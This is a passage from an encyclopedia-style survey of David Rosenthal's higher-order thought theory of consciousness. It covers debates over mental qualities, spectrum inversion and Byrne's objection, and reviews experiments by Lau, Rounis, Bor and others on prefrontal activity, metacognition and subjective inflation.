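Berger and Rosenthal also use mental qualities to explain how we see things as dogs or trains. Mental qualities are not enough on their own, because a model of a dog may look just like a dog. One must also apply the concept of a dog, the same one used in thinking about dogs, and the mental qualities dispose one to apply it. A pile of laundry can go on looking like a horse to someone who knows there is no horse in the room, they argue, because its colours and shapes keep prompting the concept of a horse. But those colours and shapes fit the concept of laundry at least as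 well, so something else must explain why the pile keeps looking like a horse.

### Similarity judgements

Most recent proposals construct quality spaces from people's judgements about their own experiences. Researchers ask people which of two experiences is more like a third, then use a statistical technique called multidimensional scaling to turn the answers into a map. Rosenthal accepts that this technique is useful, since measuring a whole space one just-noticeable difference at a time would take far too long, but he objects to using judgements about experiences to define mental qualities.

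An experimenter who shows someone the same colour twice cannot make sure that it produces the same mental quality each time, so there is no independent check on the person's judgement. Some comparisons also have no clear answer. Orange is more like red than like green, but it is unclear whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Researchers can train animals to respond to just-noticeable differences, but cannot ask them to compare their experiences.

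Rosenthal also cites experiments in which people matched colours less accurately when asked to match how the colours looked than when asked to match the object's actual colour. He takes this to show that introspection is less reliable than perception. In the paper with Berger, he uses one of these experiments to distinguish seeing a colour on its own from seeing it as the colour of an object. But seeing a colour on its own is not introspection, so the experiment cannot easily support both claims.

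Holger Lyre, who favours similarity judgements, objected in 2022 that JNDs show only which pairs of stimuli differ and cannot put experiences in order. The table above shows that counting steps can produce an order, but it might not be the order that people report. Two shades 20 steps apart might look very similar in one part of the space and quite different in another. Rosenthal holds that the number of JNDs is the only measure of similarity, so he would have to say that people who report this are wrong. Yet he also holds that people cannot be wrong about how their experiences seem to them, and that the same map describes how experiences seem.

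### Inverted colours

Rosenthal's theory holds that mental qualities depend on what they enable us to tell apart. Suppose, however, that one person's experience of red could be just like another's experience of green, although they use colour words in the same way and can tell the same colours apart. If such an inversion is possible and nobody could detect it, the theory is wrong. Ross notes in *Spectrum Inversion* that the idea occurs to people who have never read any philosophy.

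Rosenthal replies that tests would reveal an inversion. In the illustration, if only mental red and mental yellow changed places, the person would find 32 steps between red and vermilion instead of 8. But if the whole line from red to yellow were reversed, all the numbers of steps would stay the same. The reply works only if the full space of colours is asymmetrical, so that no reversal preserves every relation.

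There is good evidence that the quality space of colour is asymmetrical. In *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, Sundström gives the example that orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while red does not look like a mixture of any two colours. Young and colleagues think that the quality space of every known sense is asymmetrical. Even the space of grey shades is, because the lightest shade in view tends to look pure white.

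Rosenthal has a further argument for the case where a space is symmetrical. The qualities on one side would have exactly the same relations as those on the other, so he concludes that they would be the same qualities and the space would fold in half. This argument fails by Rosenthal's own principle. In the illustration, red and yellow are mirror images, but they are 40 steps apart and easy to distinguish, so they must produce different qualities.

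Defenders of inversion can also reject his starting point and say that mental qualities need not match what people can tell apart. Berger and Rosenthal answer that we have no good way to identify a mental quality except by the property it enables us to perceive. Defenders of inversion then have to say what exactly is supposed to be inverted, though many would say they know it from their own experience.

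### Byrne's objection

In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, a chapter in the 2022 volume on Rosenthal's work, Alex Byrne argues that there are no mental qualities. He mainly disputes Rosenthal's claim that "red" means one thing when we apply it to tomatoes and another when we apply it to experiences. Part of Rosenthal's evidence is that we call some afterimages red, although they reflect no light. Rosenthal takes an afterimage to be an experience, so he concludes that its redness must be a mental quality.

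Byrne replies that when people talk about an afterimage, they mean the patch that seems to be on the wall, not their experience of it. People can also say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade as a tomato. If "red" had two meanings, this would sound as odd as saying that a person and a low-carb diet are both healthy. He thinks "red experience" is just a philosopher's idiom, like "red tape".

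Byrne argues that if there were mental qualities, "red" would have a second meaning, because the HOT theory requires us to be readily aware of them. Since "red" has no second meaning, he concludes that there are no mental qualities. But being aware of a mental quality doesn't require a second meaning, because we could think of it as the quality we have when we see red things, using "red" in its ordinary sense. Rosenthal now describes mental qualities in much this way, and his case for them depends on what people can tell apart rather than on how they talk.

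Byrne also asks how one perception of a red marble and a green marble can have both mental red and mental green, if these differ as much as red and green do. Rosenthal can say that the perception also has mental qualities of location, but he would have to explain what joins mental red to one location and mental green to the other.

Byrne proposes that when we consciously see a tomato, we are aware of its redness rather than of a mental quality. This leads to a theory Dretske once held, that a perception is conscious because it makes us aware of things in the world. The theory implies that all perception is conscious. Rosenthal thinks that blindsight and other evidence rule this out, but Byrne replies that people with blindsight may have very poor conscious vision and be reluctant to say that they see anything.

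Berger and Rosenthal argue more generally that theories without mental qualities have trouble explaining hallucinations, or the difference between seeing something and merely thinking about it. These objections are less effective against Dretske, who held that perceptions represent colours even when nothing is there, and that they do so without concepts. He could also agree that we tell red from green because seeing red and seeing green are different states.

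## Work with psychologists and neuroscientists

Besides his arguments about speech, Rosenthal has relied on experiments as evidence for higher-order thoughts (HOTs). Some psychologists adopted his theory early. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who did much of the research on blindsight, endorsed it in a 1997 book.

Rosenthal's closest scientific collaborator has been the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. Lau and Rosenthal (2011), in *Empirical Support for Higher-order Theories of Conscious Awareness*, compared higher-order theories with three rivals. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a network of prefrontal and parietal neurons makes it available for many tasks. On information integration theory, consciousness depends on connections complex enough for one system to represent many different possibilities. First-order theories hold that a perception is conscious because of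 its own character or its own activity in the sensory areas of the brain. Lau and Rosenthal's account of the predictions comes to this:

| Theory | Can a change in prefrontal or parietal activity be enough to change awareness? | Does the theory tie awareness to good performance in perceptual tasks? | Does it tie awareness to higher functions, such as flexible control of behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
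| Higher-order | Yes | No | No |
| Global workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information integration | Yes, if the integrated system includes those areas | No | Possibly |
| First-order | No | Usually | No |

The best test therefore compares two conditions in which people perform equally well but differ in how often they are aware of what they see. If prefrontal activity differs too, that counts against first-order and global workspace theories, but not against information integration theory, which gives the same answers in the first two columns.

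Higher-order theories do not specify where in the brain HOTs occur. Lau and Rosenthal assume that perceptions depend on early sensory areas and HOTs mainly on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Even Block accepts this reading of the theory. In his encyclopedia entry of April 2026, Rosenthal still writes that higher-order awareness would "almost certainly" occur in the prefrontal cortex. But the theory could still be true if HOTs occur elsewhere, so the experiments test it only together with the assumption about location.

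### Equal accuracy, different awareness

The most important experiment is Lau's own, reported in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (Lau and Passingham, 2006). Lau and Passingham briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a mask that fitted around its outline. People said which shape it was, and then whether they had seen it or guessed. They were about equally accurate whether the mask came 33 or 100 milliseconds after the shape, but they more often said they had guessed when it came after 33 milliseconds.

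Lau and Passingham also scanned people's brains during the task. According to the extracts in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006), only the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, was more active at the longer delay. Parietal activity did not differ between the delays, although it was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Lau and Rosenthal's version of the higher-order view predicts this pattern.

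In *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking* (2012), Jannati and Di Lollo repeated the behavioural part with 30 students and got the same result, but explained it differently. At the short delay, the shape and the mask fuse into one image containing four small dark triangles, from which people could work out the shape without seeing it. They then ran a version without this clue, in which 22 people said whether a dot was missing from the left or the right of a pattern. Wherever accuracy was equal at two delays, people now said "seen" about equally often.

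A defender of Lau could reply that someone with less awareness and equal accuracy would be expected to work out the shape without seeing it. But then people's perceptions also differ, since they see triangles at one delay and a whole shape at the other. A first-order theorist can explain the difference in awareness by that difference in perception. The argument for HOTs requires equal perceptions, which equal accuracy does not guarantee.

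Another reply, from global workspace theorists, is that an unconscious channel running alongside the conscious one could keep accuracy constant while awareness changes. Lau and Rosenthal cite modelling by Brian Maniscalco and Lau in which a two-stage process, with the second stage monitoring the first, fitted the data better.

In a 2011 brain-scan study led by Navindra Persaud, Lau and others also compared awareness and performance in a case of blindsight. This time awareness was associated with parietal as well as prefrontal activity. According to a commentary in Discover Magazine, probably not all the active areas were directly linked to awareness, and nobody could tell which ones were.

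### Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex

A brain scan can show that prefrontal activity accompanies awareness, but not that it produces awareness, so Lau and Rosenthal gave much weight to a 2010 experiment by Elisabeth Rounis, Lau and others that used magnetic pulses to disrupt the prefrontal cortex. Twenty participants saw a square and a diamond side by side, said which was on the left, and rated how clearly they had seen them. The experimenters adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75 per cent. After 20 seconds of pulses to each side of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, participants were just as accurate, but their ratings were less reliable indicators of whether they were right. Sham stimulation did not have this effect.

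In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried twice to repeat the result, using the original team's software. In the first attempt, they recruited 90 people and analysed 53. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex made no more difference to how well people judged their own answers than stimulating the top of the head, the control condition. In the second attempt, they recruited 27 people and analysed 17. Nobody got worse at judging their answers after prefrontal stimulation while staying the same after control stimulation.

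The two teams disagreed about which participants to exclude. Bor and colleagues left out anyone who gave a particular kind of answer almost always or almost never, because the statistical measure of self-judgement becomes unreliable then. The same rule would have removed 13 of Rounis's 20 participants. In 2018 Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters, some of whom had been on the original team, argued from computer simulations that the exclusions were unnecessary. They pointed out that the effect appeared in Bor's first experiment when nobody was excluded.

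*Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) answered that the result appeared with only one way of calculating the measure, and disappeared in a test better suited to irregular data. The result also came mainly from an improvement in the control group, who were stimulated at the top of the head. This answer is convincing because such an improvement is not what Rounis had found. Still, Bor's group acknowledged that their pulses, which they kept within medical safety limits, may have been too weak to have an effect, so their failure to find one does not show that the prefrontal cortex has no role.

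Later results have been mixed. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* (2020), which showed people faces for about a sixtieth of a second, concluded that the lateral prefrontal cortex helps people judge their own perceptions of faces. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, called the evidence from stimulation inconsistent and registered a plan for two further experiments. *DLPFC PPC cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness* (2023), published in *Cortex*, reported that the earlier result did not recur with real figures and that stimulation had different effects with illusory ones.

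All these studies measured metacognition, here meaning how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In his 2026 entry Rosenthal calls higher-order awareness "plainly different from metacognition", since someone can be aware of a perception without being able to assess it. This distinction weakens both the evidence against his theory from the failed replications and the support for it from Rounis's original result.

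### Attention, brain damage and Malach's objection

Two brain-scan studies had suggested that prefrontal activity reflects attention rather than awareness. When people were busy with another task, visible targets produced activity in the visual areas but not in the prefrontal cortex. Lau and Rosenthal replied that nobody had asked the participants whether they consciously saw the targets. This is a fair point, but asking can itself produce prefrontal activity. Bor and colleagues discuss a later study in which researchers tracked changes in what people saw from their eye movements instead of asking them. Prefrontal activity was much lower than when people had to report the changes.

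Another objection is that damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind, but damage to the prefrontal cortex does not. Lau and Rosenthal answer that prefrontal damage is usually on one side only, and the other side can take over. They cite a rare case of a patient with extensive damage on both sides who hardly responded to anything, and monkeys that behaved as if blind after large lesions. Neither example is decisive, because the patient may have lost much more than awareness, and several of the monkeys recovered within days.

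The neuroscientist Rafael Malach had worked on a 2006 study in which a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in thinking about oneself became less active while people sorted rapidly changing images. People absorbed in looking seem to lose track of themselves but still see consciously, which is a difficulty for a theory that explains conscious seeing by thoughts about oneself. Lau and Rosenthal argued that they had a different area in mind, and that people probably saw the fast images in less detail.

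Malach published a comment on their paper later in 2011. As they put it in the title of their reply, the higher-order view "does not require consciously self-directed introspection", which would take a third-order thought. This answers the objection that we can see without reflecting on ourselves. But an unconscious HOT is still a thought about oneself, and the theory does not explain how the brain activity underlying it would differ from that underlying conscious self-reflection.

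### Changes during an eye movement

In the 1990s John Grimes studied whether viewers notice changes made to a picture while their eyes are jumping from one point to another. People often miss even large changes, an effect known as change blindness. Suppose a red parrot in a photograph turns green during an eye movement and the viewer does not notice. Rosenthal holds that she can then be aware of herself as still seeing red, although her visual system has registered green. In his 2026 entry he calls this a dramatic case of inaccurate awareness of one's own mental state, and cites 2000 experiments by Diego Fernandez-Duque and Ian Thornton as evidence that the visual system registers such changes.

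This would be much better evidence of misrepresentation than the dental patients, because experimenters control exactly what changes and when. But failing to notice a change differs from still seeming to see the old colour. The viewer might consciously see green without realising that the parrot had been red. Rosenthal's own reply to Dretske about the extra spot relies on this distinction. To establish misrepresentation, experimenters would have to show what colour people think they are seeing just after the change.

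Rosenthal later joined a project, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, to repeat and extend Grimes's work. The psychologists Brian Odegaard and Alan Lee, the philosopher Francis Fallon and others also worked on it. The group first presented its work at two conferences in 2022. A 2023 conference abstract concerned whether people detect a change more easily depending on its meaning and how well it fits the scene. The full report is a preprint, *Change Detection and Saccades*, for which Rosenthal wrote a discussion section under his own name. Saccades are the rapid eye movements during which the pictures change.

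### Subjective inflation

People see little detail or colour at the edges of their vision, but the whole scene seems detailed and colourful. This impression would be hard to explain if experience depended only on early visual processing. Lau and Rosenthal suggest that the higher-order system mistakes weak or noisy signals for good ones when people are not paying attention. They cite an experiment by Dobromir Rahnev, Lau and others in which attention made people more accurate but also more cautious. Without attention, people more often reported things that were not there.

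Rosenthal's 2019 paper on this effect, "Subjective Inflation: Phenomenology's Get-Rich-Quick Scheme", written with J. D. Knotts, Odegaard and Lau, bears on a long dispute with Block about how much we consciously see. In an experiment by George Sperling, people briefly saw twelve letters in three rows. They could name the four letters in any row if a tone indicated that row immediately afterwards, but they could not name all twelve. Block concluded that they had consciously seen every letter, and that experience therefore contains more than people can report.

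Lau and Rosenthal think people consciously saw twelve letter-like things and overestimated how many they had seen as particular letters. In later experiments, people failed to notice odd symbols in the rows they were not asked about. This weakens Block's argument, since anyone who had seen each letter clearly should have noticed the symbols, unless they forgot them at once.

Inflation is also awkward for Rosenthal. On his theory, if all twelve letters seem sharp to someone, that person experiences twelve sharp letters, even though the underlying perception is poor. He therefore cannot easily say that people overestimate what they experience, only that they overestimate what they perceive.

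### What consciousness is for, and how to measure it

In "Consciousness and Its Function" (2008), Rosenthal argued that consciousness adds little to a mental state's usefulness. Thirst can make people look for water, and the sight of a car can make them step back, even when neither state is conscious. His theory makes this easy to accept, because a higher-order thought can come or go while the state it is about stays the same, but his argument does not depend on the theory.

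Lau and Rosenthal cite experiments in which stimuli that people did not consciously see affected how they prepared for a task, pursued a goal, learned, or stopped themselves from acting. The effects were small in most of these experiments. Lau and Rosenthal argue that experimenters usually make a stimulus invisible by weakening the signal, and a weak signal would have small effects in any case. This argument is sound, but if experimenters have rarely separated consciousness from signal strength, they also have little evidence that a strong unconscious signal would do everything a conscious one does.

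Rosenthal's view also leaves open why HOTs occur at all, a question the 2011 paper lists as unsolved. He believes that HOTs about thoughts come from habits of speech, in which case they could be common without being useful. This explanation is harder to believe for HOTs about sensations, because he thinks many animals without language have conscious sensations.

Experimenters often ask people how confident they are in an answer and take high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. In "Consciousness and Confidence" (2019), Rosenthal argued that confidence and conscious perception are independent. A traveller who suspects a mirage consciously sees water without being confident that there is any, and people can have unconscious confidence in unconscious perceptions. He added that experimenters who count only conscious confidence are using consciousness to measure consciousness.

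The examples show that confidence does not always match consciousness. The charge of circularity is weaker, because a measure only has to vary with what it measures, not explain it. Confidence ratings could still be useful in ordinary laboratory tasks, where few people suspect a mirage. Rosenthal's position also limits the evidence he can use. Rosenthal could discount the results from Bor's group because it asked about confidence rather than clarity, but some of the evidence for inflation also consists of confidence ratings.

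### The theories of Lau, Brown and LeDoux

Lau's theory differs from Rosenthal's in what the higher-order state represents. In Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, Lau proposes that a perception is conscious when a higher-order state represents it as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment. Rosenthal's HOTs represent only which state one is in, not whether it is reliable. Lau's version fits more easily with experiments on noisy signals and does not seem to require the concept of seeing. But it has trouble explaining mirages, which a traveller can consciously see without trusting. Lau can answer that an automatic process in the traveller's brain classifies the signal as reliable even though she does not trust it.

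Rosenthal and Lau have also disagreed about what determines the quality of an experience. Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought (HOT) alone determines it, even when the HOT misrepresents the perception. In earlier work, Lau allowed that the perception and the higher-order state could determine it together. The 2011 paper leaves the question to experiments that would try to predict what people experience from prefrontal activity, sensory activity or both.

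In 2026 Rosenthal criticised Lau for comparing the brain mechanism behind higher-order awareness to an inner sense. He argues that consciousness is a psychological phenomenon, so a theory has to explain it in psychological terms. The criticism seems a little unfair, since judging whether a signal is reliable is a psychological task as well as a neural one.

The philosopher Richard Brown disagrees with Rosenthal about how to answer Block's argument about HOTs about states that do not exist. Rosenthal accepts that the conscious state in these cases does not exist, while Brown holds that the higher-order state is itself the experience. Brown's view makes the experience a state that exists, but it abandons the idea that a state is conscious because one is aware of it.

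In *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, Lau and Brown argue that conscious experience without a first-order state actually occurs. Lau and Rosenthal had already pointed to rare cases of Charles Bonnet syndrome in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations. But these patients still had some visual cortex, so their hallucinations may have depended on first-order states.

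The 2011 paper raises, but does not answer, the questions of whether octopuses might have higher-order states and whether a robot with the right first-order and higher-order mechanisms would be conscious. In May 2017 Rosenthal spoke at a workshop series on technology and consciousness run by the research institute SRI. His talk, "Mental Qualities without Consciousness", expanded one he had given to philosophers in 2014.

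Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his research on how the brain responds to threats, has applied the higher-order approach to emotion. He and Brown argued in 2017 that circuits deep in the brain can detect danger and make the body react without a feeling of fear. On their view, a person feels afraid when higher-order states in the cortex represent her as in danger, drawing on her memories and what she knows about fear. Rosenthal could accept that the bodily reaction is unconscious, but he also allows that fear itself can be unconscious, whereas LeDoux uses the word "fear" only for the conscious feeling.

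Despite these differences, Brown, Lau and LeDoux often defend the higher-order approach together. In *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, they object, as Rosenthal does, to critics who equate consciousness with metacognition. Rosenthal wrote a commentary with Brown and LeDoux in 2021 and spoke on memory at a 2024 event in LeDoux's honour. He has also worked with opponents of the approach. In 2017 he, Lau, Block and others published a paper on separating the effects of attention from those of consciousness.
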